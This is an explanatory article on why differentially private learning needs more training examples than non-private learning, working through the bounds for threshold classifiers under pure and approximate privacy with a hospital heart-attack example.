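# Why differentially private learning needs more data than non-private learning, and how much of the gap carries over to fine-tuning language models

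## What do sample complexity and differential privacy mean?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation may depend on any single input record. Differentially private learning applies that limit to the training of a predictive model, so that including a person's record in the training data reveals almost nothing about that person to anyone who sees the finished model. A learner that can depend only slightly on each record often needs more records to reach the same accuracy as a non-private learner. Theoretical computer scientists have been working out how many more since 2008, and their answers range from almost none to infinitely many, depending on what the learner has to learn and how strict the limit is.

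*What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) introduced private learning with an example in which each record holds a person's gender, age and blood pressure history, with a label for whether that person has had a heart attack. Suppose a hospital wants to train a classifier on such records to predict heart attacks, then share it with other clinics while revealing almost nothing about any one patient, whether the label or the rest of the record. The data ratio is the number of examples needed with this privacy requirement divided by the number needed without it, at equal accuracy. If 1,000 records would be enough without the requirement, a data ratio of 3 would mean the hospital needs 3,000 with it.

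The hospital might instead fine-tune a language model, which means taking a model that a company has already trained on a vast amount of mostly public text and training it a little further on a smaller collection, here its own clinical notes. Those notes are confidential, and Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* that outsiders can sometimes extract portions of the training data from a finished language model.

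### Learning from examples

The number of examples a learner needs is usually defined using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. The framework starts with a set of possible examples (here, patients' measurements) and a class of rules, each of which gives every example one of two labels. An unknown probability distribution generates the examples, and the learner receives n of them, drawn independently, with their labels. It then returns a rule, whose error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same distribution. This error must be at most α, except with probability at most β, which allows for an unrepresentative sample. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the hospital wants a rule that is right about at least 95% of future patients, and accepts a 1% risk that an unrepresentative sample will keep the learner from finding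 one.

In the realizable case, some rule in the class labels every example correctly. In the agnostic case, the labels may be noisy or follow no rule in the class, and the learner only has to come within α of the error of the best rule in the class. Predicting heart attacks is surely an agnostic problem, since no formula in age and blood pressure predicts them perfectly. But the theory of private learning is cleanest in the realizable case, and many of its sharpest theorems concern that case.

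The sample complexity of a class is the smallest n with which some learner meets the standard for every possible true rule in the class and every distribution of examples. Because this is a worst-case figure, a particular hospital whose data is easier to learn from may need fewer examples. The definition also ignores computing time, so a learner counts even if it would take centuries to run.

A proper learner must return a rule from the class. An improper learner may return any rule, such as a majority vote over several rules from the class, which need not belong to the class. The distinction matters because a proof that proper private learners need many examples does not rule out an improper one that needs fewer.

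Much of the theory relies on one very simple class of rules, the thresholds. Given N points in order, such as the N possible readings of a blood test, a threshold labels every point up to some cut-off 0 and every point after it 1. There are N + 1 thresholds, counting the two that give every point the same label. Alon, Livni and colleagues (2019) stress in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* that many other classes contain thresholds. Thresholds are the one-dimensional version of half-spaces, which split data with a flat boundary and underlie kernel methods and neural networks.

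Thresholds are easy to learn without privacy. The learner can choose any cut-off that fits its sample, and the resulting rule is wrong only about points between that cut-off and the true one. For the error to exceed α, a stretch of points next to the true cut-off, on one side or the other, must have probability at least α and contain none of the n examples. The chance of that is at most 2(1 − α)^n, so (1/α) ln(2/β) examples are enough. For α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, this comes to 106. The formula does not depend on N, so 106 records are enough whether a test has a hundred possible readings or a trillion.

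The quantity that matters is the VC dimension v, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single point either label. But given two points, no threshold puts the "after" label on the earlier one and the "up to" label on the later one, so v = 1 however large N is. Learning a class with a large v takes many examples because, if the class can label v points in all 2^v ways, the labels of the points already seen carry no information about the others, and the learner has to see most of them.

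For a general class in the realizable case, the non-private sample complexity is (v + log(1/β))/α, up to a constant factor that is the same for all classes. Any learner that returns a rule consistent with its sample achieves this up to an extra factor of log(1/α) on v. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed that factor with an improper learner that takes a majority vote over rules trained on heavily overlapping parts of the sample. Proper learners cannot avoid the factor in general, according to the survey of known bounds by Ben-David and colleagues. In the agnostic case, α² replaces α in the denominator, so at 5% error the factor 1/α = 20 becomes 1/α² = 400.

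So realizable learning without privacy takes v/α examples, up to logarithmic factors. Private learning takes at least as many examples as non-private learning, because any algorithm that learns privately also counts as a learner when privacy isn't required.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Two datasets of the same size are neighbours if they differ in exactly one example. In the form that Dharangutte and Sanyal (2026), in *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning*, give, a randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours S and S′ and every set E of possible outputs,

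Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

E can be any event an observer might care about, such as "the published model gives this man a high risk". With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, swapping the man's record for another can raise or lower the probability of that event by a factor of at most 1.105. With ε = 1, the limit is a factor of 2.72. The guarantee is called pure differential privacy when δ = 0 and approximate differential privacy when δ is small but positive.

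The threshold learner described earlier can fail this test. If it sets the cut-off at the highest reading among the patients with the first label, it publishes one patient's reading. Changing that patient's record can reduce the probability of the original output from 1 to 0, which fails the test for every finite ε unless δ is 1. A useful private learner therefore has to randomise. It can pick a rule at random, with better-fitting rules more likely (the exponential mechanism), or add noise to each step of training, as in DP-SGD, the private version of the standard training method for neural networks.

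Kasiviswanathan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy has to hold only for data drawn at random from a distribution, while privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including datasets no real hospital would collect. They give a reason for the stricter condition on privacy: an attacker may already know a good deal about the patients, and given that knowledge the records no longer look like a random draw.

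An old survey technique, due to Warner, illustrates both the definition of differential privacy and why it requires more data. Each respondent gives the correct answer to a sensitive yes-or-no question with probability 2/3 and the incorrect one with probability 1/3. If one person's true answer changes, the probability of a recorded "yes" from that person changes by a factor of two, between 1/3 and 2/3, so the survey satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = ln 2, about 0.69. Let p be the true share of people whose answer is yes. The expected recorded share is 1/3 + p/3, so the analyst has to multiply by three to recover p, which also triples the sampling error. When p is near one half, the survey therefore has a data ratio of nine, meaning it needs nine times as many respondents as a survey with truthful answers to be equally accurate.

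A hospital that holds the raw records can give a far more accurate answer, because it can compute the exact share in those records and then add noise once. The noise needed for privacy then shrinks as 1/n, while ordinary sampling error shrinks only as 1/√n, so privacy adds little error to a single average over a large dataset. Learning is harder because the learner must choose one rule from a great many without letting the choice depend heavily on any one record.

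The definition concerns one changed record, but it also limits the effect of changing several, a property called group privacy. The factor e^ε applies once for each record, so for r records it becomes e^(rε). The additive term also grows, from δ to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((r−1)ε)) in the version Dharangutte and Sanyal state. If ε = 1 and a family of five have all been patients, the permitted factor is e^5, about 148, and δ grows 86-fold. An output with a probability of 0.5% when other people's records replace the family's could have a probability of 74% with the family's own records, so the guarantee hardly protects them. At ε = 0.1, the factor for the same family is only 1.65. A private learner can learn only because the limit loosens as more records change, which allows a pattern across hundreds of records to affect the output much more than any single record may.

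The rule of thumb is that δ should be well below 1/n for a dataset of n records. Canonne (2021), in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?*, describes an algorithm that picks a random fraction δ of the records and publishes them in the clear. It satisfies the definition, even with ε = 0, because any given patient's record has only a probability δ of affecting the output. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.001, the hospital would publish ten complete patient files. At δ = 1/n it would still publish one. Theorists often require δ to shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/n, alongside a small constant ε such as 0.1. Canonne also explains that the private algorithms used in practice do not fail in this all-or-nothing way. In those, the probability of a privacy loss beyond ε falls smoothly as the loss gets larger. But the definition alone permits publishing complete records, so δ has to be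 small enough to rule that out.

### The Littlestone dimension and the iterated logarithm

The VC dimension v applies when examples come from a fixed distribution. In the harsher setting of online learning, examples arrive one at a time, and the learner must predict each label before seeing it. An adversary chooses both the examples and the labels, and the only restriction is that some rule in the class must fit everything the adversary has announced. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) defines the Littlestone dimension L of a class as the smallest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee against such an adversary. Although online learning doesn't involve privacy, L rather than v determines which classes can be learned under approximate differential privacy.

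For thresholds, the game is a binary search in which the learner is wrong at every step. Let N = 7. A threshold gives label 1 to points up to its cut-off and label 0 to points after it, so the cut-off can be any integer from 0 to 7.

- The adversary shows point 4. The learner predicts 1, and the adversary announces 0. The cut-off must now be 0, 1, 2 or 3.
- The adversary shows point 2. The learner predicts 0, and the adversary announces 1, which leaves cut-offs 2 and 3.
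- The adversary shows point 3. The learner predicts 1, and the adversary announces 0. Only cut-off 2 remains.

That makes three mistakes, and the threshold with cut-off 2 fits all three announced labels, so the adversary has followed the rules. If the learner had predicted differently at any step, the adversary would have announced the opposite label and kept the other half of the thresholds. The learner can limit its mistakes to three by always predicting the label that most of the surviving thresholds give. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so only one of the eight is left after three mistakes. In general, L is log₂(N + 1), rounded down. For the N = 2^64 values that a 64-bit number can take, the adversary can force 64 mistakes.

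In every finite class, the VC dimension v is at most the Littlestone dimension L, and L is at most the base-two logarithm of the number of rules. *Differentially Private PAC Learning*, a survey post from 2020, illustrates these bounds with thresholds. Their VC dimension is 1, the lowest possible for a class with anything to learn, while their Littlestone dimension is as high as the number of rules permits. If private learning needs more data for a reason that the VC dimension doesn't capture, thresholds are a natural place to look for the effect.

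The amount of extra data that privacy requires depends on the iterated logarithm of N, written log* N, which is the number of times one must take the base-two logarithm before the result falls below two. Starting from 2^64, the first logarithm gives 64, the second 6, the third 2.58 and the fourth 1.37, so log*(2^64) = 4. Some authors, including Alon and colleagues, continue until the result is at most one, which adds at most one to the count and makes no difference to bounds that ignore constant factors. The function grows so slowly that it first reaches 5 at N = 2^65536, a number with almost 20,000 digits. A sample complexity proportional to log* N therefore stays modest for any range of readings a hospital could record. But log* N has no upper limit, so the sample complexity becomes infinite for thresholds on infinitely many points.

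## How many more examples does pure differential privacy require?

Under pure differential privacy, the number of examples needed to learn a threshold over N points grows in proportion to log N, whereas without privacy it does not depend on N. An algorithm that works for every finite class of rules achieves this growth rate, and group privacy arguments prove that no purely private learner can achieve a slower one.

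### The exponential mechanism

The exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar developed for auction design, picks one item at random from a fixed list, giving better items higher probability. For learning, the list is a finite class H of rules. If m(h) is the number of examples in the sample that h mislabels, the mechanism outputs h with probability proportional to e^(−ε·m(h)/2). With ε = 1, each extra mistake multiplies a rule's probability by 0.61, so a rule with 20 more mistakes than another is about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen.

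Changing one record changes every m(h) by at most one, so each rule's weight changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The mechanism divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, which also changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Each rule's probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as pure differential privacy requires.

Each rule that makes at least k more mistakes than the best rule is picked with probability at most e^(−εk/2). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance of picking any of them is at most |H|·e^(−εk/2), which equals β when k = (2/ε) ln(|H|/β). *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, 2026) states the same bound for any score, multiplied by the most that one record can change the score. It also gives a "structural" version for approximate privacy, in which the list of rules to choose from may depend on the data.

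In the realizable case the best rule makes no mistakes. To keep the mistakes below a fraction α of the sample, the learner therefore needs

n = (2/(αε)) ln(|H|/β).

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues introduced this generic private learner, which needs O(log|H|/(αε)) examples when β is fixed. For thresholds on 2^64 points with α = 0.1, ε = 1 and β = 0.05, the formula gives about 947 examples. That is about 26 times as many as the non-private learner from the previous section, which needs about 37.

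The figure of 947 examples limits mistakes on the sample but not on new patients. Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer (2014), in *Characterizing the Sample Complexity of Private Learners*, give a general proof that covers both, but its constants are loose, and 10% error on new patients with 95% confidence would take almost 8,800 examples. When the true rule is in H, a more direct calculation gives a much smaller number. Averaged over random samples, the learner chooses any given rule with true error above α with probability at most e^(−nα(1 − e^(−ε/2))). Summing this bound over all the rules shows that 1,204 examples are enough for the same guarantee.

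In the agnostic case, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues prove that 6(ln|H| + ln(1/β)) · max{1/(αε), 1/α²} examples are enough. The standard non-private bound for a finite class also contains ln|H|/α², so when ε is at least α, the two bounds differ by at most a constant factor. But this comparison favors the private learner, because the non-private bound can use the VC dimension v instead of ln|H|, and v may be far smaller. A class with VC dimension v can label N points in at most roughly N^v ways, so ln|H| can exceed v by a factor of about ln N.

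### The packing argument

A packing argument proves that no proper private learner can avoid the dependence on N. The argument uses one imaginary hospital for each cut-off c from 1 to N − 1. Half of that hospital's patients have reading c, the other half have reading c + 1, and the true threshold has cut-off c. Every other threshold mislabels at least half of these patients, so a proper learner with a target error below one half must output the threshold with cut-off c.

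1. The learner succeeds with probability at least 1 − β on average over samples. So for each c, there is some dataset S_c of n records on which it outputs c with probability at least 1 − β.
2. Any two of these datasets differ in at most n records. By group privacy, the learner run on S_1 outputs c with probability at least (1 − β)e^(−εn).
3. This holds for all N − 1 values of c at once. The outputs are different rules, so their probabilities on S_1 cannot sum to more than one, and (N − 1)(1 − β)e^(−εn) ≤ 1.
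4. Rearranging gives n ≥ (1/ε) ln((N − 1)(1 − β)).

With N = 2^64 and the same ε and β as before, the learner needs at least 45 examples. Changing the hospitals slightly makes this bound depend on the accuracy α. Suppose most patients have reading 1, which all the thresholds label the same way, and only slightly more than a fraction α have each of the readings c and c + 1. Any threshold other than c still has an error above α. But a typical sample now differs from a dataset containing only reading 1 in about 2αn records instead of n, so group privacy forces the learner's output distributions to be much closer together. For α = 0.1, averaging over the number of records in the sample with reading c or c + 1 raises the minimum to about 150. A proper learner with these parameters therefore requires between about 150 and 1,204 examples.

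### Why improper learners escape the packing argument

Step 3 relies on each hospital requiring a different output. An improper learner does not need a different output for each one, because a single rule from outside the class can be correct for many hospitals. For example, the rule that labels odd readings 0 and even readings 1 is correct for every two-reading hospital with an odd c, and the opposite rule is correct for every one with an even c. These two rules are enough for all N − 1 hospitals, so their probabilities put no useful limit on n.

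For some classes, this freedom removes the extra requirement entirely. A point function labels a single point 1 and all others 0, like a test for one exact combination of answers on a questionnaire. In *Bounds on the Sample Complexity for Private Learning and Private Data Release* (2010), Beimel, Kasiviswanathan and Nissim proved that a proper learner of point functions on N points needs on the order of log N examples under pure privacy. They then found a fixed list of about log N other rules that contains a good approximation to every point function under every distribution. Running the exponential mechanism on this list takes on the order of log log N examples. With a different construction, they reduced the requirement to a constant.

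Choosing the list at random is a simpler way to get a constant. Each rule in the list labels each point 1 independently with probability α/2. It therefore labels the true point 1 with probability α/2, and there is at least a one-half chance that the other points it labels 1 have total probability at most α. A random rule is thus good enough with probability at least α/4, and a list of (4/α) ln(1/β) such rules contains a good one with probability at least 1 − β. For α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, that is 120 rules, however large N is. The chosen rule is strange because it labels about 5% of all possible points 1, but the distribution seldom produces a point that the rule mislabels.

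### Representation dimension

Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer used random lists to give an exact measure of how many examples pure privacy requires. Suppose a method draws a finite list of rules at random, without looking at any data. The method represents a class if, for every true rule in the class and every distribution of examples, the list has a probability of at least 3/4 of containing a rule with error at most 1/4. The representation dimension of the class is the natural logarithm of the length of the longest list the method can draw, using the method that makes this length as small as possible.

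A class with a small representation dimension can be learned privately. The learner draws a list of rules without looking at the data, so the draw reveals nothing about them, and then uses the exponential mechanism to choose a rule from the list. To reduce the error from 1/4 to α, it uses lists of majority votes, each over about 14 ln(2/α) rules. This multiplies the logarithm of the list's length by a factor of order log(1/α).

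The proof of the converse is the packing argument without the requirement that answers differ. Suppose a purely private learner that needs n examples is run on a dummy dataset of n identical records. For any true rule and distribution, there is some real dataset on which the learner outputs a good rule with probability at least 1/2. By group privacy, it outputs a good rule on the dummy dataset with probability at least e^(−εn)/2. If it runs about 2.8·e^(εn) times on the dummy dataset, the outputs include a good rule with probability at least 3/4. These outputs form a valid random list, so the representation dimension is at most εn plus about 1. Diluting the data with uninformative records, as in the hospital example above, makes the bound depend on α again.

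Beimel and colleagues conclude that, for improper learners, the sample complexity of pure private learning is the representation dimension divided by αε, up to constants and a factor of log(1/α). Therefore, no purely private algorithm can do much better than the exponential mechanism with a well-chosen list of hypotheses.

### Thresholds as a communication problem

The representation dimension is hard to calculate directly, and for thresholds it was unclear whether a cleverly designed random list could be short. Feldman and Xiao (2015), in *Sample Complexity Bounds on Differentially Private Learning via Communication Complexity*, settled this question by translating it into a communication problem. Alice knows a rule f from the class, Bob knows a single point x, and they share random coin flips. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then give the label f(x) correctly with probability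 at least 2/3. The number of bits Alice has to send is the one-way communication complexity of the class, which Feldman and Xiao proved equals the representation dimension up to a constant factor.

To turn a random list into a message, Alice and Bob use the shared coins to draw the list. Alice finds a rule on it that is close to f and sends its position, which takes k bits if the list has 2^k rules. Bob applies that rule to x. Conversely, once the coins are fixed, each message Bob might receive determines his answer for every point and so defines a rule. Messages of k bits therefore give a list of 2^k rules. A list has to be accurate only on average over a distribution of points, while Bob has to succeed on every point. A minimax theorem due to Yao reconciles these requirements, because the best worst-case error with shared coins equals the best error on the hardest distribution of inputs.

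For thresholds, Alice holds a cut-off, Bob holds a reading, and Bob has to work out which is larger. Miltersen and colleagues showed in 1998 that for numbers of b bits, the message length must be proportional to b. Learning thresholds on N = 2^b points therefore requires on the order of log N examples under pure privacy, whether the learner is proper or improper. The two alternating rules from before don't avoid this requirement, because they work only for hospitals with two neighbouring readings and the learner must handle every distribution.

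Feldman and Xiao extended the result to every class through the Littlestone dimension L. In the online game, the adversary can force L mistakes because it has a tree of questions L levels deep, in which every sequence of answers fits some rule. Alice can therefore encode any string of L bits as a rule that gives those answers. If Bob knows the first few bits, he can follow them down the tree to the next question, whose answer under Alice's rule is the next bit. A message that lets Bob evaluate the rule thus lets him recover any bit of the string given the earlier ones, and known results show that such a message cannot be much shorter than the string. If L = 64 and Bob may be wrong a tenth of the time, the message must be at least 34 bits long.

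Pure differential privacy requires at least on the order of L examples, where L is the Littlestone dimension, and L can be far larger than the VC dimension v. For classifiers that draw a flat boundary in a space of ten measurements, each recorded with 16 bits, the VC dimension is 11 and the Littlestone dimension is at least 720.

### What a small δ changes

All these lower bounds require δ to be zero. Under pure privacy, the learner must give at least a little probability on every dataset to each answer that some other dataset might require. When δ is positive, the group-privacy bound allows the learner to give those answers zero probability once e^(−εn) falls below roughly δ. Dharangutte and Sanyal recount that the bound from representation dimension still holds under approximate privacy, but only up to about log(ε/δ). For ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−6), that caps the bound at 13.8, however large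 the class.

Point functions are the simplest example of how relaxing pure privacy can reduce the number of examples a proper learner needs. *Private Learning and Sanitization* (Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer, 2014) gives a learner that counts how often each point appears with label 1, then adds noise to the gap between the two highest counts. If the noisy gap exceeds (1/ε) ln(1/δ), the learner outputs the function for the point with the highest count. Otherwise it outputs a random point function. With α = 0.1, ε = 1, β = 0.05 and δ = 10^(−6), the proof requires about 1,460 examples for any large number of possible points N. When N = 2^64, this is more than the generic pure learner's 1,204. But if each point is a record of 1,000 yes-or-no answers, so that N = 2^1000, the packing argument shows that a proper learner with pure privacy needs at least 4,370.

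Feldman and Xiao found a class for which pure privacy requires many examples even from improper learners, although L is small. The class is defined on a plane of p² points (x, y), where p is prime and arithmetic is modulo p. Each rule labels the points of one line y = ax + b with 1 and all other points with 0. An online learner can predict 0 until it has made two mistakes, which reveal two points and hence the whole line, so L = 2. Two different lines share at most one point, so a single rule cannot approximate many of them, and Alice needs at least log₂ p − 7 bits to describe her line well enough for Bob to be right four times in five. The pure sample complexity is of order log p, which grows without limit as p increases.

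Under approximate privacy, the dependence on p disappears. Feldman and Xiao's learner splits the data into groups and works out an answer from each:

- If a group contains two different points with label 1, the answer is the line through them.
- If it contains only one such point, the answer is the rule that labels that point alone 1.
- If it contains none, the answer is the rule that labels everything 0.

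The learner then counts how many groups would have to change their answer to change the most common answer, adds noise to this count, and publishes the most common answer if the result exceeds (1/ε) ln(1/(2δ)) + 1. This threshold is about 14 groups for ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−6). One record affects only one group, so it changes the count by at most one. If changing one record would change the most common answer, the count is only one, and the learner publishes that answer with probability at most δ. The method can still fail if, at the chosen group size, about half the groups contain one point of the line and half contain two, because then no answer is clearly the most common. Choosing the group size at random makes this unlikely. The learner needs on the order of (1/(αε)) log(1/δ) log(1/β) examples in total for every p.

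Waiting for one cut-off to fit clearly better than the rest does not work for thresholds, because many neighbouring cut-offs fit a typical sample equally well, and changing one record can change which of them fit. Learning thresholds still takes far fewer examples under approximate privacy than under pure privacy, but the number required continues to grow with N, at the rate of the iterated logarithm.

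## Why does learning a threshold cost more even under approximate privacy?

Under approximate differential privacy, the number of examples needed to learn a threshold must still grow with N, the number of possible points, but only as fast as the iterated logarithm log* N. Theorists proved this lower bound for all learners in 2019, and by 2022 they had a learner that nearly matches it.

### Why the best cut-off reveals too much

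The obvious way to learn a threshold is to publish a cut-off that fits the sample, such as the midpoint between the highest reading labelled 0 and the lowest reading labelled 1. Suppose 500 patients have a reading of 100 and label 0, and another 500 have a reading of 200 and label 1. The midpoint is 150. If one patient with label 0 had a reading of 198 instead, the midpoint would be 199, so the published cut-off depends heavily on one person.

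Adding noise to the cut-off does not solve the problem. To hide a jump of 49, the noise has to be at least about that large. But at another hospital every patient might have a reading of 150 or 151, and the same noise would usually produce a rule that misclassifies every patient with one of those readings. With 2^64 possible readings, the gap between the two groups could be anything from 1 to almost 2^64, and noise that hides the largest jumps makes the cut-off useless when the gap is small.

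Bun, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions*, reduced the difficulty to a simpler task called the interior point problem. Given n points, the algorithm must return any point that is no lower than the lowest of them and no higher than the highest. Without privacy this is trivial, because any of the n points will do. With privacy, it takes as many records as proper learning of thresholds, up to a constant factor, because each task can be turned into the other:

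- To find an interior point with a threshold learner, label the lower half of the points 0 and the upper half 1. A cut-off outside the range of the points would mislabel half of them, so an accurate learner has to return one inside it.
- To learn a threshold with an interior point algorithm, give it only the records closest to the boundary, a small fraction of the sample from each side. Any interior point of those records is a cut-off that mislabels few examples.

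Bun and colleagues point out that the problem would be easy if the algorithm knew the distribution of the points, because it could return the median of that distribution without looking at the data. The problem is hard because the points could be anywhere and at any scale.

### Searching for the right scale

In the same paper as their private learner for point functions, first presented in 2013, Beimel and colleagues gave a threshold learner that finds the scale first. It looks for a length J such that some interval of length J contains many examples of both labels, while no interval half as long does. Once it has J, the rest is easy:

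1. Divide the line into intervals of length 2J, and do so again with the intervals shifted by J. In at least one of the two divisions, a single interval contains the whole stretch with many examples of both labels.
2. Score each interval by the number of examples it has of its rarer label. Only the interval that contains the true cut-off has both labels, so every other interval in that division scores zero. The learner can then use the noisy-gap method from the previous section, which works however many intervals there are.
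3. Cut the chosen interval into quarters. Each quarter is half as long as J, so it has few examples of at least one label, and one of the five end points is therefore a good cut-off. The exponential mechanism picks among the five.

The learner only has to consider powers of two for J, which leaves 65 candidates when N = 2^64. Choosing among these ordered candidates is a smaller problem of the same kind, so the learner applies the same method again, and the next round has only about seven candidates. There are at most log* N rounds. But each round's quality margin is one eighth of the previous round's, so the number of examples needed grows as 2^(O(log* N)), or roughly 8^(log* N).

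### Shrinking N to log N in each round

Bun and colleagues reduced the number of records needed to about 2^(log* N) with a simpler recursion for the interior point problem. Their algorithm writes each record in binary, pairs the records at random, and replaces each pair with the number of leading bits they share. Records of 64 bits become numbers from 0 to 64. An interior point of those numbers gives the length of a prefix that many but not all of the records share, and the algorithm uses this length to find an interior point of the original records. Each round of pairing halves the number of records, so each additional round doubles the number needed.

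Kaplan, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *Privately Learning Thresholds*, avoided the halving by comparing every record with a single path through a tree. A small example with 16 possible points, numbered 0 to 15, and records at 3, 5, 6 and 12 shows how a round works:

1. Arrange the points as the leaves of a binary tree. The root, at level 0, covers 0–15, its two children cover 0–7 and 8–15, and so on, so the tree has log₂ N levels of branching.
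2. Follow a path down from the root, here towards 6, and replace each record with the level at which it separates from the path. The record at 12 separates at level 0, when the path turns towards 0–7. The record at 3 separates at level 1, and the record at 5 at level 2.
3. Find an interior point of these levels, using the same method on the smaller problem. Suppose the answer is level 1.
4. Go to the path's node at that level, which covers 0–7. Some record separated earlier, so it lies outside this range, and another separated later, so it lies inside. One end of the range must therefore lie between two records. Here it is 7, which lies between 6 and 12.

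Each round reduces a problem with N possible points to one with about log₂ N possible levels. The iterated logarithm appears in the bound because it counts the rounds until nothing is left to find. For 64-bit records, that takes four rounds.

The path depends heavily on the data, so the algorithm does not release it. At each branching, the algorithm chooses the next node at random, strongly favouring the side with more records, and it stops when few records remain. Kaplan and colleagues prove that neighbouring datasets then lead to neighbouring lists of levels with nearly the same probability, so if the next round protects the levels, it also protects the original records. Each round sets aside a number of records proportional to (1/ε) log(1/δ), both for this guarantee to hold and to leave enough records on either side of the answer for the last step to be private.

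Each round thus loses a fixed number of records instead of half the dataset. But all the rounds together have to satisfy the privacy guarantee. If each of the log* N rounds gets an equal share of ε, each has to set aside log* N times as many records, and the total grows as (log* N)². A more careful analysis lowers this to about (log* N)^1.5, because the total privacy loss over k steps grows roughly as √k instead of k.

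*Õptimal Differentially Private Learning of Thresholds and Quasi-Concave Optimization* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) removed the remaining extra factor of √(log* N). Each record that the algorithm sets aside belongs to only one slice of the data, but deleting a record can have a domino effect on other slices, which makes it hard to avoid splitting ε across the rounds. For example, if an algorithm cuts a sorted dataset into slices of ten, deleting the first record moves the boundary of every later slice by one.

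Cohen and colleagues fix this by adding a random number of records to each slice. If the slice that contains the extra record is also one record larger, all later slices are the same as they would have been without it. They show that each affected slice has at least a one in six chance of realigning the runs with and without the extra record in this way. The number of affected slices therefore does not grow with the number of rounds. It is constant on average and, except with a tiny probability, at most logarithmic in the inverse of that probability.

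The resulting number of records, as given in *Differentially Private Quasi-Concave Optimization* (2025), is

n = O((1/ε) · log* N · log²(log* N/(βδ))).

This is linear in log* N, apart from the logarithmic factor. The improvement does not extend to the more general problem that Beimel and colleagues' method solves, which is to choose from an ordered list of options whose quality rises to a peak and then falls. For that problem, where N is now the number of options, Cohen and colleagues prove that the smallest achievable error is about 2^(log* N).

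### A lower bound for proper learners

Bun and colleagues also proved that any private algorithm for the interior point problem needs on the order of log* N records, so private proper learners of thresholds do too. Their proof reverses the recursion by turning an algorithm that handles n + 1 records over N possible points into one that handles n records over only about log N possible points.

Suppose the smaller problem has three records, 2, 4 and 3. We pick a random seven-digit number, say 4170296. For each record, we write a number that shares that many leading digits with 4170296 and is random afterwards, such as 4193385, 4170851 and 4176120. Then we run the private algorithm on all four seven-digit numbers and count how many leading digits its answer shares with 4170296.

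If the answer is an interior point, the count is at least 2, because all four numbers start with 41 and so does everything between them. The count exceeds 4 only if the answer also matches the fifth digit of 4170296, which is random and independent of the other three records. A private algorithm's output can depend only slightly on one record, so it matches that digit with probability at most e^ε/10 + δ. Bun and colleagues use base 1/δ instead of base ten, which makes a match very unlikely. The count is then almost certainly between 2 and 4, so it solves the smaller problem.

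The task is impossible with a single record that is either 0 or 1, because returning an interior point would mean publishing the record. Each additional record allows N to grow at most exponentially, apart from the change of base. So n records are enough only if N is at most a tower of about n exponentials, which means n must be at least on the order of log* N.

In slides on this work, Bun and colleagues compare the construction to a problem in distributed computing. Processors arranged in a ring must each choose one of three colours so that no two neighbours match. Cole and Vishkin showed in 1986 that T processors can do this in about log* T rounds. In each round, every processor replaces its label with the position of the first digit where the label differs from its neighbour's, together with that digit. Linial later proved that about log* T rounds are necessary.

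### A lower bound for all learners

The interior point argument applies only to learners that return a single cut-off, so it does not cover improper learners. Bun and colleagues left open whether an improper learner could avoid the dependence on N, and in 2019 Alon and colleagues proved that it cannot.

The proof starts with any learner with ε = 0.1 whose error is at most 1/16 with probability at least 15/16. It converts this learner into one that is accurate on every fixed dataset that some threshold fits, which increases the sample size n by at most a factor of nine. The proof then uses datasets of n different points, with the lower half labelled 0 and the upper half labelled 1. For a point x outside the dataset, it examines the probability that the learner's output gives x the label 1.

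1. The learner might treat some readings specially, for example by labelling even readings differently from odd ones. Ramsey's theorem makes it possible to avoid such complications by looking at only some of the points. In its simplest form, the theorem states that any six people include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. More generally, if N is large enough and each set of n + 1 points has one of a limited number of colours, there is a large collection of points in which all such sets have the same colour.
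2. Here, the colour of a set lists n + 1 probabilities. For each point in the set, it gives the probability that the learner labels that point 1 after training on the other n, rounded to a multiple of 1/(100n). Within the collection, the probability for x therefore depends, up to rounding, only on how many records lie below x. Call it p₀ when there are none, p₁ when there is one, and so on up to pₙ.
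3. Because the learner is accurate, one of these probabilities is at most about 1/3, and a later one is at least about 2/3. There are at most n steps between them, so at least one step, say from pᵢ₋₁ to pᵢ, is an increase of at least 1/(4n). This increase happens at the i-th record.
4. Now keep all the other records fixed and let the i-th record move through the points of the collection between its neighbours. Let r be the level halfway between pᵢ₋₁ and pᵢ. Wherever the record is, the learner labels points just below it 1 with probability less than r, and points just above it with probability greater than r.
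5. Someone who runs the learner on the same dataset D times, with D of order n² log n, can estimate these probabilities well enough to tell whether they are above or below r. A binary search then finds the record. It checks the middle point, continues in the half where the crossing must be, and ends at the correct position with probability at least 2/3.
6. Privacy limits how well this search can work. The datasets for different positions differ in only one record, so D runs of the learner together satisfy differential privacy with parameters 0.1D and δD. On any one of these datasets, the search must therefore return each possible position with probability at least e^(−0.1D)/2. These probabilities cannot sum to more than one, so the number of positions is at most exponential in roughly n².

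The last step uses the packing argument from the previous section, but with the recovered position of one record instead of the learned rule. The argument still works when δ is positive because the datasets are neighbours, so δ grows only by a factor of D rather than exponentially in n.

The version of Ramsey's theorem that Alon and colleagues use gives a collection of positions whose size is roughly N after taking the logarithm n times. Step 6 shows that this size is at most exponential in about n², so taking about log* n more logarithms brings it below one. Therefore log* N is at most n + log* n plus a constant, and n must be at least of order log* N.

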